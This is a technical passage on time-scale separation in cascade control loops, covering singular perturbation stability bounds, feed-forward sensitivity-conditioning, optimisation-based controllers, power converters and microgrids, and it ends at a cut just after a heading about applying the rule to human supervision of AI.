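If the tuned loops are too close in speed, the engineer can speed up the inner one or slow down the outer one. Speeding up the inner loop usually means better hardware, such as a more responsive sensor or a valve that starts to move sooner. Slowing the outer loop is free, but McMillan, like Shinskey, objects that it weakens the response to disturbances, and he prefers external-reset feedback. Mark Darby, another contributor to the column, has used a closely related method on distillation columns where a slow composition analyser sets the target for a temperature loop. This arrangement very often cannot reach the recommended ratio.

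In other cases the engineer should give up the cascade. Brian Hrankowsky, also writing in McMillan's column, describes plants that use the same jacketed-reactor cascade on small vessels as on large ones. As the vessel shrinks, the jacket becomes large relative to the tank and eventually responds more slowly than the tank does. The engineer then has to slow the outer controller so much that a single loop would work better. In very small vessels, Hrankowsky recommends controlling only the jacket, because the contents follow it at a fixed offset. Darby's example is a gas-pressure controller placed above a flow controller. Gas pressure can change about as quickly as flow, so the cascade makes control worse, and the flow controller is one more thing that can fail.

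### The cost of stacked layers

Even a factor of five or ten between adjacent loops becomes large over several layers, because it multiplies with each one. Suppose the fastest loop has a time constant of 1 second and has four layers above it. At a ratio of 5, the time constants of those four layers are 5, 25, 125 and 625 seconds. At a ratio of 10, the top layer's time constant is 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

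Stacks this high are common. Control Global describes a reactor-temperature controller that sets the target for a jacket-temperature controller, which sets the target for a coolant-flow controller, which sets the target for the valve's positioner. The positioner often contains two nested loops, making five in all.

Skogestad describes a large ratio as one that "eats up" the available time window. The calculation can also run in the other direction, from the time available to the ratio that fits. With n steps between the bottom loop and the top one, the largest equal ratio is

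R = (time constant of the top loop / time constant of the bottom loop)^(1/n)

If the top loop must have a time constant of ten minutes, the bottom loop has a time constant of 1 second, and there are four steps between them, the ratio at each step can be at most 4.9. To keep a ratio of 10, the bottom loop would need a time constant of 0.06 seconds, which is far too fast for an ordinary control valve. Skogestad suggests either accepting a smaller ratio or tuning the inner loops more tightly, but dead time limits how tightly they can be tuned. Engineers with many nested loops therefore tend to use ratios near the bottom of the recommended range, where the loops have less protection against changes in the equipment.

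If a slow top layer is responsible for keeping the plant within a limit, operators have to keep the setpoint further from that limit to allow for larger swings. Skogestad points out that this distance costs money whenever the most profitable operating point is at the limit. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* describes a similar problem where several units share a resource, such as oil wells that draw on one supply of gas. A central coordinator raises the price of the resource when total use is too high, and each unit's local controller responds by using less. Because the coordinator is at least five times slower than the local controllers, the units can exceed the shared limit until the price has risen enough to reduce their use.

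The paper's remedy is to have a fast controller enforce the limit. In selected units, an override takes over from the normal local controller as soon as total use exceeds the limit, while the slow coordinator keeps looking for the most economical allocation. Skogestad gives the same advice for chemical plants, where engineers usually have the fastest layer enforce a limit that the process must never cross.

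## The case for calculating the ratio from the coupling between loops

The rule of four to ten uses only the speeds of the two loops. It ignores how strongly each loop disturbs the other, which can differ greatly between two cascades with the same R. Singular perturbation analysis, the mathematics of systems with a slow part and a fast part, accounts for this coupling and gives each system its own limit. According to Saberi's 1983 doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *Stability and Control of Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems*, control engineers at first used the method mainly to simplify models with too many variables. By the late 1970s they were also using it to design controllers.

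### The slow model and the fast model

The analysis starts from two equations:

x' = f(x, z)

ε z' = g(x, z)

Here x is the slow part, such as the temperature of a product, and z is the fast part, such as the temperature of the jacket around it. A prime means a rate of change. The functions f and g describe the equipment and its controllers together. Because z' equals g divided by ε, halving ε makes the fast part twice as fast. So ε behaves like 1/R, apart from a constant factor that depends on how one writes the equations.

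*Sensitivity-conditioning* contains an example small enough to solve by hand:

x' = x − 2z

ε z' = (x − z)/2

If z stayed at zero, x would grow without limit, because its rate of change is proportional to x. The fast part prevents this by following x and pushing it back twice as hard.

Setting ε to zero gives the slow, or reduced, model. The second equation then loses its rate-of-change term and becomes z = x. Substituting this into the first gives x' = −x, which settles with a time constant of 1. Engineers make the same simplification when they tune an outer loop as if the inner loop reached its setpoint instantly.

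The fast model, called the boundary-layer model, holds x constant and uses the rescaled time σ = t/ε. The second equation then becomes dz/dσ = (x − z)/2, so z approaches x with a time constant of 2 in σ, or 2ε in ordinary time. Both models are stable, and the ratio of their time constants is R = 1/(2ε).

The steps are the same for any f and g. Solving g(x, z) = 0 for z gives z = h(x), the value at which the fast part would settle if x were held constant. The reduced model is x' = f(x, h(x)), and the boundary-layer model is dz/dσ = g(x, z) with x held constant.

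In 1952 Andrey Tikhonov proved that the reduced model is a good approximation when ε is small, provided that the fast part settles at h(x) for every frozen x and starts close enough to do so. As ε shrinks towards zero, x in the full system follows the reduced model more and more closely over any fixed stretch of time. The fast part also follows h(x), except during a brief period at the start, called the boundary layer, when it is still catching up.

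Tikhonov's theorem covers only a limited stretch of time, so it doesn't rule out an oscillation that grows too slowly to show up in that time. In 1961, Klimushchev and Krasovskii proved that if the reduced and boundary-layer models are both stable in a strong enough sense, the whole system is stable for every ε below some threshold. Exponential stability, in which deviations shrink at least as fast as some decaying exponential, is usually strong enough, but for the boundary-layer model the same exponential must hold for every frozen x. Stronger coupling lowers the threshold, but never to zero. Knowing that the threshold exists is of little use to a designer without some idea of its size.

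### Saberi and Khalil's estimate of the threshold

*Quadratic-type Lyapunov functions for singularly perturbed systems* (Saberi and Khalil, 1984) estimated the threshold from the properties of the two simpler models. A Lyapunov function is similar to a measure of stored energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. Finding such a function proves that the system is stable.

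Saberi and Khalil took one Lyapunov function for each model and added them together with weights. If the weighted sum also falls along every path of the full system, the full system is stable. This happens for every ε below

ε* = α₁α₂ / (α₁γ + β₁β₂)

The table explains the five constants. Its last column gives their values for the example, using x²/2 as the slow part's Lyapunov function and (z − x)²/2 as the fast part's.

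| Constant | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | How strongly the slow part settles while the fast part is exactly on target | 1 |
| α₂ | How strongly the fast part settles while the slow part stands still | 1/2 |
| β₁ | How strongly an error in the fast part disturbs the slow part | 2 |
| β₂ | How strongly the slow part's own movement shifts the fast part's target | 1 |
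| γ | How strongly an error in the fast part shifts the fast part's own target, by way of the slow part | 2 |

The values come from rewriting the example in terms of the fast part's error, y = z − x. The slow equation becomes x' = −x − 2y, where the first term gives α₁ = 1 and the second gives β₁ = 2. The fast part's target is x, so the target moves at the rate −x − 2y, which gives β₂ = 1 and γ = 2. With x held fixed, the error shrinks at the rate y/2 in stretched time, so α₂ = 1/2.

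A fast part that settles more strongly raises the threshold, and stronger coupling lowers it. If the slow part has no effect on the fast part's target, β₂ and γ are both zero, so the formula sets no limit on ε. It also sets none if the fast part has no effect on the slow one. Two loops therefore need different speeds only if each affects the other. In one of Saberi's examples, making the slow part's effect on the fast part 100 times stronger lowered the threshold by a factor of 100.

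For nonlinear systems, the choice of weights also determines how large a disturbance the guarantee covers. In one of Saberi's examples, the highest threshold for ε that any choice of weights gives is 0.0596. A different choice lowers the threshold by about a tenth, to 0.0534, but guarantees recovery from a wider range of starting points, which seems well worth the reduction.

### Three limits for one example

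For the example, the formula gives

ε* = (1 × ½) / (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) = 1/8

One can get a better result from the same Lyapunov functions by keeping track of plus and minus signs. With a weight of 1/3 on the slow function and 2/3 on the fast one, the sum changes at the rate

−x²/3 − (2/3)xy + (2/3)xy − (2/3)(1/(2ε) − 2)y²

The two terms in xy cancel. The remaining sum is negative whenever 1/(2ε) is greater than 2, so the system is stable for every ε below 1/4. Saberi and Khalil's formula uses the same weights but ignores the sign of each constant. It therefore has to allow for both coupling terms increasing the sum at once, which never happens here, and this halves the limit to 1/8.

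The exact limit comes from the roots of the characteristic polynomial, also called eigenvalues, as it did for the cart:

s² + (1/(2ε) − 1)s + 1/(2ε) = 0

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when ε is below 1/2, the limit that *Sensitivity-conditioning* also gives. When ε is between 1/4 and 1/2, the system is stable, but every weighted sum of x² and y² rises for a while on some paths before it falls, so a proof that relies on such sums cannot establish stability there.

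| Method | Guarantees stability for ε below | R above | Damping ratio at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saberi and Khalil's formula | 1/8 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Same functions, with signs | 1/4 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Eigenvalues (exact) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The formula is four times stricter than stability requires, but some of the excess is useful as a margin for damping. A designer who calculates the exact limit still has to add a margin, and neither calculation shows how large it should be.

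Saberi points out that when ε is above the estimated threshold, the system may be unstable or the test may have failed to detect its stability. The size of the error varies. In another of Saberi's examples, keeping the signs raises the bound from 0.5 to 1, which is the exact limit. For a small electrical network with a known ε, a related formula estimated the slowest time constant at 0.258 seconds, and the true value was 0.256.

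### Systems with the same speeds but different limits

The formula's limit of R = 4 happens to match the minimum in Skogestad's rule. To see that this is a coincidence, one can change the slow equation to

x' = ax − (a + 1)z

and leave the fast equation alone. The number a is the rate at which x would grow if the fast part stopped responding. The reduced model is x' = −x whatever the value of a, and the boundary-layer model doesn't change either. The two time constants, and therefore R, are the same in every version.

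| Slow equation | Formula requires R above | With signs | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x' = −z (a = 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x' = x − 2z (a = 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| x' = 10x − 11z (a = 10) | 22 | 11 | 10 |

The version with a = 0 is the tank without dead time, which is stable at any ratio. The version with a = 10 is unstable at R = 5 and oscillates for ever at R = 10, so even the rule of thumb's preferred value would fail. That version is extreme, because without control x would grow ten times faster than the finished loop settles, and an engineer who knew this would probably tune the outer loop more tightly. But somebody who knew only the two time constants could not tell the three systems apart, and no single ratio can be right for all of them.

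### Optimisation algorithms as outer controllers

Some outer controllers look for the best operating point by running an optimisation algorithm on live measurements. In a power grid, for example, such a controller could keep adjusting the generators to meet demand at the lowest cost. The grid and its existing fast controllers are the inner part, and the algorithm is the outer part.

Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, calculated how slow the algorithm has to be. They began with gradient descent, which changes the plant's inputs in the direction that reduces the cost fastest, at a speed proportional to the cost's slope. Here ε is the algorithm's gain, so a smaller ε slows the outer part rather than speeding up the inner one, but the effect on their ratio is the same.

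Hauswirth and colleagues assume that, for any fixed input, the plant approaches a single steady state exponentially. They also assume that the slope of the cost changes smoothly. In Saberi and Khalil's symbols, the plant and the algorithm together then settle at a point where the cost has no slope, provided that

ε < α₂ / (β₁β₂)

As before, α₂ measures how strongly the plant settles when its inputs are fixed. β₁ measures how much the algorithm's output changes when the plant is away from its steady state, and β₂ measures how much a change of input disturbs the plant. Hauswirth and colleagues write the same bound as γ/(ζL). They then derived conditions for several other algorithms. In the table, B is the bound above.

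| Algorithm | How it differs from gradient descent | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | Keeps the inputs within fixed limits | ε no greater than B |
| Newton | Adjusts each step for the curvature of the cost | ε below B times the smallest curvature |
| Heavy ball | Has momentum, with constant friction | Gain squared, divided by friction, below B |
| Saddle point | Enforces limits on the plant's outputs in the long run | ε below B divided by a number greater than 1 |
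| Subgradient | Allows costs with sharp corners | No guarantee at any gain |
| Nesterov's accelerated gradient | Has momentum, with friction that fades over time | Fails eventually at any gain |

The last two algorithms work well on a computer, where they don't have to wait for a physical plant to respond. A subgradient method can minimise a function such as the absolute value of x, whose slope is +1 or −1 however close x is to zero. The algorithm therefore pushes as hard near the optimum as far from it, and a small error in the plant can reverse the push, a jump that no finite β₁ can cover. In a simulation by Hauswirth and colleagues, the algorithm reached the optimum when the plant responded instantly but did not settle there when the plant had its own dynamics.

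Nesterov's method fails more slowly. Its friction falls in proportion to 1/t, so the condition for momentum methods may hold at first but must eventually stop holding. The simulated system behaved well initially and later became unstable, so a brief test might have missed the problem.

Saturation causes trouble in ordinary cascades, so it is encouraging that input limits do not tighten the bound in the projected gradient's condition. The algorithm's own output stops at the limit, which prevents windup.

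The bound can be far below the gain at which a system becomes unstable. Hauswirth and colleagues tried gradient descent on two randomly generated plants, each with 20 internal variables and five inputs. The first became unstable only when the gain was more than 10 times the bound, and the second only above 290 times. When run at the bound, the first system converged about as fast as its reduced model. The second was still stable at 200 times the bound, but it converged much more slowly than its reduced model predicted. Raising the gain towards the true limit can therefore make an outer loop slower to settle.

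Stability doesn't guarantee that the outer loop reaches the right target, either. The survey *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the cost function has two equally low points, at −1 and 1. The plant is stable but oscillates, with a damping ratio of 0.2. From one starting point, the reduced model always goes to 1, but the full system went to 1, went to −1 or diverged, depending only on the gain. Routh's test shows that the system is stable close to either low point for any gain below 0.25, but not which one it will reach from further away.

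### Power converters with four timescales

*Sensitivity-conditioning* notes that conditions of this kind are hard to derive for more than two timescales unless the layers have a special structure. *A Lyapunov framework for nested dynamical systems on multiple time scales* (Subotić, Groß and colleagues, 2019) studies one such structure, in which each layer responds only to the slower layers and to the next faster one. It applies the result to a grid supplied through power converters.

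The system has four layers. From slowest to fastest, they are a reference model in each converter, which sets the voltage that the converter should produce; the currents in the transmission lines; a voltage controller; and a current controller. No controller sets the line currents directly, and their time constant is a property of the cables, so the designer has to fit the other layers around it.

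The condition for the slowest layer has two parts. The network must not be too heavily loaded, with a margin of c, and the reference model's gain η must satisfy

η < c / (2ρd(c + 5s + 10d))

where ρ is the lines' time constant, d is the strength of the best-connected converter's links to the network, and s is the largest power setting of any converter divided by its voltage squared. Slower lines or larger power settings require a slower reference model. When c is small, halving it roughly halves the permitted gain. The ratio that a grid needs can therefore change with the load on it, even if nobody alters the equipment.

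The next condition requires the voltage controller to be fast enough compared with the lines. If all the converters are identical, it is

(1 + Kᵢ/Kₚ) / (Kᵢ/C − 1) < 4ηm / (b(1 + 4η²))

Kₚ and Kᵢ are the controller's proportional and integral gains, and C is the converter's output capacitance. On the right, b measures how strongly the lines connect the converters, and m is the stability margin that remains after the first condition. Increasing Kₚ makes the left side smaller. The condition for the current controller has the same form on the left, with an inductance in place of C, and its right side depends on the gains already chosen for the voltage controller.

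The designer can therefore work from the outside in, fixing the reference model first, then the voltage gains, then the current gains. Subotić and colleagues acknowledge that power engineers usually tune in the opposite order. Working from the outside in lets the designer adapt each new layer to the coupling above it, but it may require a current controller faster than the hardware allows.

Subotić and colleagues estimate that their bounds are too cautious by a factor of about ten for each timescale. In a smaller numerical example, they describe a bound within a factor of ten of the true value as "only mildly conservative". Errors of that size multiply across the layers, so a designer who followed every bound would need an enormous spread of speeds. Subotić and colleagues present the conditions as proof that some set of gains will work, and as a guide to which gain to change, in which direction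 and in what order.

A much smaller ratio worked in their simulation, in which three converters handled a jump in load from 125 to 1,875 watts and the loss of one converter. The component values and proportional gains give time constants of about 0.34 milliseconds for the voltage loop and 0.17 for the current loop, so R was only 2. Both controllers had very weak integral action, so the two loops probably behaved much like the tank with proportional control, which overshoots by only 4% at that ratio. The voltage loop was about 12 times as fast as the lines.

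### Guarantees about safety limits

A stable system can still cross a limit on its way to equilibrium. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) extends the method to rule this out. It starts with a controller that keeps the reduced model inside a safe region, such as a set range of angles for a robot arm's joints. It then proves that the same controller keeps the full system safe if ε is small enough and the fast part starts close enough to its target. The closer the slow part is to the edge of the region, the less error the fast part may have.

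The region the proof covers grows as ε shrinks, and in the limit it becomes the whole region that was safe for the reduced model. Di Gregorio and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a two-joint arm with realistic motors and on a six-joint industrial arm. For the industrial arm, the fast part was an optimisation algorithm whose output the controller used before the algorithm had converged.

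The proof requires the controller to keep the reduced model safe with some margin to spare. *Safe Control of Feedback-Interconnected Systems via Singular Perturbations* (2026) shows how much depends on that margin. One of its conditions on ε is

ε < 4mνb / (K₁² + 4mK₂)

where m is the margin, b measures how strongly the fast part settles, K₁ and K₂ measure the coupling, and ν is a fraction that the analyst chooses. If m is zero, the bound is zero as well. A controller that uses up the entire safe region on paper therefore gets no guarantee from this result, however fast the inner loop is. When m is small, doubling it nearly doubles the lag that the proof can tolerate in the fast part.

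### When the constants are uncertain

Few engineers know the constants in these formulas, and this is the main practical objection to the method. The objection is weaker for simple loops than it looks. If each part is a single variable and the equations are linear, Saberi and Khalil's condition reduces to

R > 2kβ₁/α₁

where k is how far the fast part's target moves when x changes by one unit. In a cascade with a proportional outer controller, k is that controller's gain, which the engineer chose. A step test gives β₁, the rate at which x starts to change when somebody displaces the fast part by one unit. And 1/α₁ is the outer loop's closed-loop time constant, which the rule of thumb also requires. For the worked example, the condition gives 2 × 1 × 2/1 = 4, as before.

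For larger systems, Hauswirth and colleagues say that engineers can often estimate the plant's constants by measuring how quickly it settles, without writing down a Lyapunov function. The remaining constant comes from the cost function and a model of how the plant's steady state depends on its inputs. A guarantee still holds if engineers underestimate how strongly each part settles and overestimate the coupling, though it becomes more conservative.

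If the system is linear and its equations are known, a computer can find the eigenvalues and the exact limit. Mathematicians have still kept improving the estimates for such systems, partly because a formula shows which constant matters most. An early bound, published by Zien in 1973, required integrals over the system's whole response. Saberi's version and a different bound in *A New Parameter Estimate in Singular Perturbations*, a University of Maryland report, need only the solutions of two standard matrix equations. For a class of nonlinear systems, *Lur'e Lyapunov Function and Absolute Stability Criterion for Lur'e Singularly Perturbed Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) offers an algorithm that gives a less cautious bound than earlier methods.

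Changes in the equipment are harder to deal with. The threshold is proportional to α₂, so if a valve's response could fall to a quarter of normal, as in Vassnes's tests, the engineer has to use a quarter of the usual α₂. In the worked example, this raises the required R, measured on the healthy plant, from 4 to 16, while the exact limit rises only from 1 to 4. A calculation based on worst-case constants can therefore require more separation than the rule of thumb it was meant to improve on.

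The equations also leave out dead time, which an analyst has to approximate with a chain of extra lags. A valve with a rate limit doesn't settle exponentially after a large disturbance, so the guarantee covers only disturbances too small to make the valve reach that limit. Dead time and rate-limited valves are both common in chemical plants. The method is probably most useful for motors, robots and power converters, whose physics engineers can write down accurately, and for unusual systems in which the coupling is strong enough to make a standard ratio unsafe.

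Even if the designer knows the exact threshold, meeting it can slow the whole system. *Sensitivity-conditioning* points out that every inner loop has a top speed, so in practice a small ε means a slow outer loop. It proposes changing the fast equation instead, which stabilises the worked example without requiring any separation between the loops' speeds.

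## The case for designs that need no separation

The worked example shows how much speed a system can lose when a designer slows the outer loop to separate it from the inner one. At ε = 1, the slow model has a time constant of 1 and the fast model a time constant of 2, so R is ½. The system is unstable, and each full swing is about eleven times as large as the last. Suppose the fast part can go no faster, but the slow part is an optimisation algorithm that the designer can slow by any factor. The best R is then about 5.8, where the oscillation just disappears. Disturbances fade with a time constant of about 4.8 at that R, and more slowly if R is larger.

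Neither part needs that long by itself, and the method that *Sensitivity-conditioning* proposes lets each run at its own speed.

### Giving the inner loop its target's rate of change

An inner loop normally receives only its current setpoint. If the outer controller raises the jacket's setpoint by 0.5 °C per minute and the jacket loop has a time constant of two minutes, the jacket temperature trails its setpoint by 1 °C for as long as the rise continues. The outer controller's later corrections are partly a response to this lag.

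Sensitivity-conditioning removes the lag by adding a term to the fast equation:

z' = g(x, z)/ε + S x'

The sensitivity S is how far the fast part's target moves when x changes by one unit. Multiplying S by x' gives how fast the target is moving. Engineers call this product a feed-forward term because it acts on an expected change before an error appears. When each part is a single variable, S is minus the slope of g with respect to x, divided by the slope of g with respect to z.

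In the worked example the fast part's target is x itself, so S = 1. At ε = 1 the fast equation becomes

z' = (x − z)/2 + (x − 2z) = 1.5x − 2.5z

and the characteristic polynomial is

s² + 1.5s + 0.5 = (s + 1)(s + ½)

The eigenvalues are −1 and −½, so the time constants are 1 and 2, exactly those of the separate slow and fast models.

This works because the slow part no longer disturbs the fast part's error, y = z − x. The error's equation is now y' = −y/2, so the error shrinks at the same rate however x moves. The slow equation is still x' = −x − 2y, so the error still disturbs the slow part. But β₂ and γ in Saberi and Khalil's formula are now zero, so the limit on ε disappears.

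The extra term vanishes when x stops moving, so it doesn't change where the system settles. *Sensitivity-conditioning* proves that, near an equilibrium, the system with this term always has the eigenvalues of the separate models. If both models meet a stricter condition, the system also returns to equilibrium from any starting point. The outer part can even be faster than the inner part. The proof extends to any number of layers without the special structure that Subotić and colleagues needed, although each layer needs a feed-forward term for every slower layer.

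### The cart, the converter and a nested optimisation

For the cart with two PI controllers and a fixed position setpoint, the target speed changes at the rate (pₛ − p) − v. The controllers already measure everything in that expression. The treated inner equation is

dv/dt = k(vₛ − v) + k² ∫(vₛ − v) dt + (pₛ − p) − v

Both oscillations now have a damping ratio of 0.5 at every k. The cart is therefore stable even at k = 0.1, where the inner loop is ten times slower than the outer one. Without the extra term, it was stable only for k above 1.32.

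The feed-forward term also helped the simulated power converter at all three inner-loop speeds. The voltage now settled quickly even with the slowest inner loop, which had been unstable without the term. A faster inner loop was no longer needed for stability, but it still reduced overshoot, which became negligible at the fastest speed.

A further test used two nested optimisation problems, in which the outer problem's objective depends on the inner problem's solution. The usual method improves both solutions at once but takes larger steps on the inner one. Near the solution, the equations reduce to those of the worked example. When the inner steps were twice as large as the outer ones, the method failed to converge. When they were four times as large, it converged but oscillated. With the feed-forward term, it converged quickly with equal step sizes.

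### Backstepping

Control engineers had a similar technique, backstepping, long before. The designer first treats z as if it were the input and works out the value of z that would stabilise x. The designer then steps back to the real input and chooses it to make z follow that value, including a term for how fast the value changes.

Backstepping requires an explicit formula for the fast part's target. In a cascade, the outer controller calculates the target, so the formula is available, and *Sensitivity-conditioning* notes that its method is then equivalent to backstepping apart from one extra proportional term. The newer method also works when there is no explicit formula, as in the nested optimisation, where the target is the solution of another problem, because it needs only the slopes of g at the system's current position.

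*On the Dynamics of Control*, which calls the rule of 3 to 10 ad hoc, reaches the same feed-forward term by a geometric argument. It replaces the inner PI controller of a buck converter, a circuit that steps down a direct voltage, with this term and a correction proportional to the current error. In simulation, both voltage and current settled better than with two PI controllers. By the published values, the current error had a time constant of about 1.4 milliseconds, compared with about 0.5 for the voltage loop's proportional action alone, so the inner loop was slower by this measure. However, the comparison used only one set of gains for the two PI controllers, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

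### When one part ignores the other

Backstepping and sensitivity-conditioning both produce a system in which the fast part's error affects the slow part, but not the other way around. If the system is linear, its eigenvalues are those of the two parts, so it is stable at any ratio of their speeds if each part is stable.

Nonlinear systems are riskier, because a temporary error in the fast part may throw the slow part so far off that it never returns. *A Compositional Approach to Certifying Almost Global Asymptotic Stability of Cascade Systems* (Welde, Kvalheim and Kumar, 2023) gives conditions that rule this out without any separation in speed. Each part must settle from almost every starting point when the other is at rest, with exceptions such as a pendulum balanced exactly upright. Once the fast part has settled, the slow part must have no lasting behaviour other than resting at isolated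 equilibria, and no path of the whole system may run off to infinity.

Their example has two rotating parts, each similar to a damped pendulum. If the inner part were stuck at 90°, the outer part would swing more and more widely. But the inner part doesn't stay there, and the pair comes to rest from almost any starting point, even though neither part is faster than the other.

### A stability condition that ignores the plant's speed

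The methods described so far add a term to the inner loop. In *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*, Bianchi and Dörfler (2024) instead looked for cases where an existing controller is already stable at any speed. They studied the gradient controller for which Hauswirth and colleagues had derived a maximum gain.

Let Vₓ measure how far the plant is from its best steady state, and Vᵤ how far the plant's input is from its best value. With ε for the algorithm's gain, as before, the condition has three parts:

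Vₓ' ≤ −μ₁Vₓ + θ₁Vᵤ

Vᵤ' ≤ ε(−μ₂Vᵤ + θ₂Vₓ)

θ₁θ₂ < μ₁μ₂

The constants μ₁ and μ₂ measure how strongly the plant and the algorithm each settle, and θ₁ and θ₂ measure how strongly each disturbs the other. The last line requires the settling to outweigh the disturbance. Neither the gain nor the plant's time constant appears in it.

Saberi and Khalil added two Lyapunov functions together. Bianchi and Dörfler use whichever is larger:

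V = max(ξVₓ, Vᵤ)

where the weight ξ lies between θ₂/μ₂ and μ₁/θ₁. Suppose ξVₓ is the larger. Then Vᵤ is smaller than ξVₓ, so it can push Vₓ up at a rate of at most θ₁ξVₓ. That is less than μ₁Vₓ, the rate at which Vₓ falls by itself. The same reasoning applies when Vᵤ is the larger, because ε multiplies both of the terms that compete. Changing the gain alters how quickly the larger function falls, but it always falls.

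The condition is hard to meet because each part must settle even if the other is stuck. The worked example doesn't meet it because x grows when z is held at zero. The tank without dead time is stable at every R, but it doesn't meet the condition either, because its level doesn't return to the setpoint if the flow is stuck.

Bianchi and Dörfler's first numerical example is a lightly damped plant with two variables and an unmeasured disturbance. The cost is 0.01u² + y², where u is the input and y the output. They report that the condition requires the cost's curvature in u to exceed 0.0198. It is 0.02, so stability is guaranteed at any gain, whereas the earlier result allowed only gains below 10.1. In simulation, the controller followed changes in the disturbance too slowly at low gains and quickly at a gain of 100. At still higher gains it converged but overshot and oscillated, so some stable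 gains are still poor choices.

The figure of 0.0198 is correct if y is the plant's second variable, but the paper defines y as the first. That definition raises the required curvature to 0.198, which the cost function doesn't meet, and Routh's test shows that the system is unstable for gains between about 112 and 2,260. The theorem is unaffected, but the error shows how much its guarantee depends on the coupling, since measuring a different variable of the same plant is enough to lose it.

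A designer can always satisfy the condition by adding an input penalty to the cost function, but the controller then settles away from the true optimum. Bianchi and Dörfler describe this as a trade-off between steady-state and transient performance. For one input, one output and a quadratic cost, their bound implies that the controller cancels less than half of a steady disturbance's effect on the output. In the first example, with y as the second variable, it cancels about 1%.

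The second example has a nonlinear plant and tight limits on the input, and the controller can cancel only about 10%. At high gains, the controller switched the input rapidly between its two limits, which would wear out a real valve. The condition therefore suits problems in which control effort must be kept low and a partial correction is acceptable. It is of little use for an ordinary temperature loop, which uses integral action to remove the whole error.

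### Microgrids with a slow inner loop

Some designers of microgrids, which are small electrical networks with their own generators, have deliberately made the inner loops slower than the outer ones. Skaga, Sadabadi and Bergna-Diaz (2025), in *Stability of DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Control Frameworks*, studied a 48-volt network in which four generators should each carry the same fraction of their rated current. The outer controllers exchange messages with their neighbours to set that shared fraction. Each inner controller then adjusts its generator's voltage, within fixed limits, until the generator's current matches the fraction.

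The outer loop was faster than the inner one, with time constants of 0.01 and 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 1 millisecond for the inner loop's integrator. Singular perturbation analysis can show that such an arrangement is stable, because it requires one part of a system to be much faster than the rest, and that part may be the outer loop. The outer controllers converge on a common target almost at once, and the inner ones approach it gradually.

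The proof also requires leakage, a term that makes the integrator gradually lose what it has accumulated. Leakage shortens the integrator's effective time constant. At the original settings, the required leakage would have cut it to about 3 microseconds, making the integrator faster than the outer loop. Skaga and colleagues lowered the integrator's gain until a much smaller leakage was enough. The effective time constant was then about 0.155 milliseconds, only one and a half times the longer of the outer loop's two time constants. They considered this sufficient, and the simulated network stayed stable when loads changed and generators disconnected.

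Leakage also reduces accuracy, as Bianchi and Dörfler's penalty does. Under extreme load changes, currents differed from their agreed share by up to 42%. With load changes of no more than 50%, the error stayed within the 5% tolerance until the largest generator disconnected, when it reached 9.8%. The messages must also travel very fast, which probably limits the design to compact networks such as those on ships.

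Skaga, Sadabadi and Bergna-Diaz (2026), in *DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Distributed Control*, drop the requirement for fast messages. They assume only a "less traditional" separation, in which the inner integrators are slower than everything else, so the messages can be faster or slower than the currents in the cables. The proof still requires a large gap in speed, so the microgrids are evidence against the rule that the inner loop must be faster, not against separation itself.

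*Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* does not support either kind of design. Its optimisation method received the same measurements as a conventional converter controller and could combine them differently. It produced almost the conventional structure, a current loop inside a voltage loop, and the paper concludes that the inner loop has to be faster, though it could not derive a minimum ratio. The ratio depended on how heavily the method penalised different errors, and changing one penalty moved it from about 10,000 to 0.01.

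### Model error, large inputs and dead time

Besides the setpoint, sensitivity-conditioning needs the outer variable's rate of change, which the controller must either calculate from a model or get by differentiating a noisy measurement. It also needs S and, to produce the right extra movement, a measure of how strongly the valve or motor acts on the inner variable. Bianchi and Dörfler's controller needs only the slope of the plant's steady output with respect to its input, which engineers can estimate while the plant is running.

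The worked example shows the effect of a wrong estimate of S. In the table, ε is still 1, the true value of S is 1, and the rest of the feed-forward term is assumed to be exact.

| Estimate of S | Damping ratio | Time constant of the slowest part to fade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feed-forward) | −0.35 | Grows |
| 0.25 | 0 | Never fades |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 1 | No oscillation | 2 |
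| 2 | No oscillation | 6.7 |

An estimate 25% too low reduces damping somewhat but does not slow the response. An overestimate is safe here, though it does slow the response. The tolerance for underestimates shrinks as the coupling grows. If the slow equation in the example is x' = 10x − 11z and R is still ½, the estimate must be at least 86% of the true value.

*Sensitivity-conditioning* addresses the concern about model error by proving that the system with an inexact S is input-to-state stable if both separate models settle from any starting point at a guaranteed rate. A bounded error in the feed-forward term then causes only a bounded deviation, which disappears if the error does. Even an inexact term vanishes at equilibrium, so it doesn't cause a permanent offset as leakage or a penalty on the input does.

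The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the error in the feed-forward term is the error in S multiplied by x'. If x starts to swing more widely, the error grows too, and it is not guaranteed to stay bounded. The worked example meets all the theorem's conditions, yet it is unstable when S is estimated as zero. A designer therefore still has to find out how accurate the estimate of S must be, and the paper calls for stronger guarantees of performance under model error.

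The extra term can also require large inputs. If x jumps to 1 while z is at 0, the treated fast part must start moving at a rate of 1.5 instead of 0.5. A valve already at its rate limit can't do that, so the method helps least in the large disturbances that Shinskey describes. Dead time is also a problem, because a feed-forward signal takes as long to reach the process as any other signal. The models in both papers leave out dead time.

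Designers can reduce these demands by combining the two approaches, as *Sensitivity-conditioning* suggests for systems whose inputs saturate. Slowing the outer part makes x' smaller, which shrinks the extra term, and also allows a less accurate estimate of S. At R = 5, an estimate only 46% of the true value is enough to stabilise the strongly coupled version, and at R = 8, 19% is enough.

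## Whether the cascade rule applies to people supervising AI

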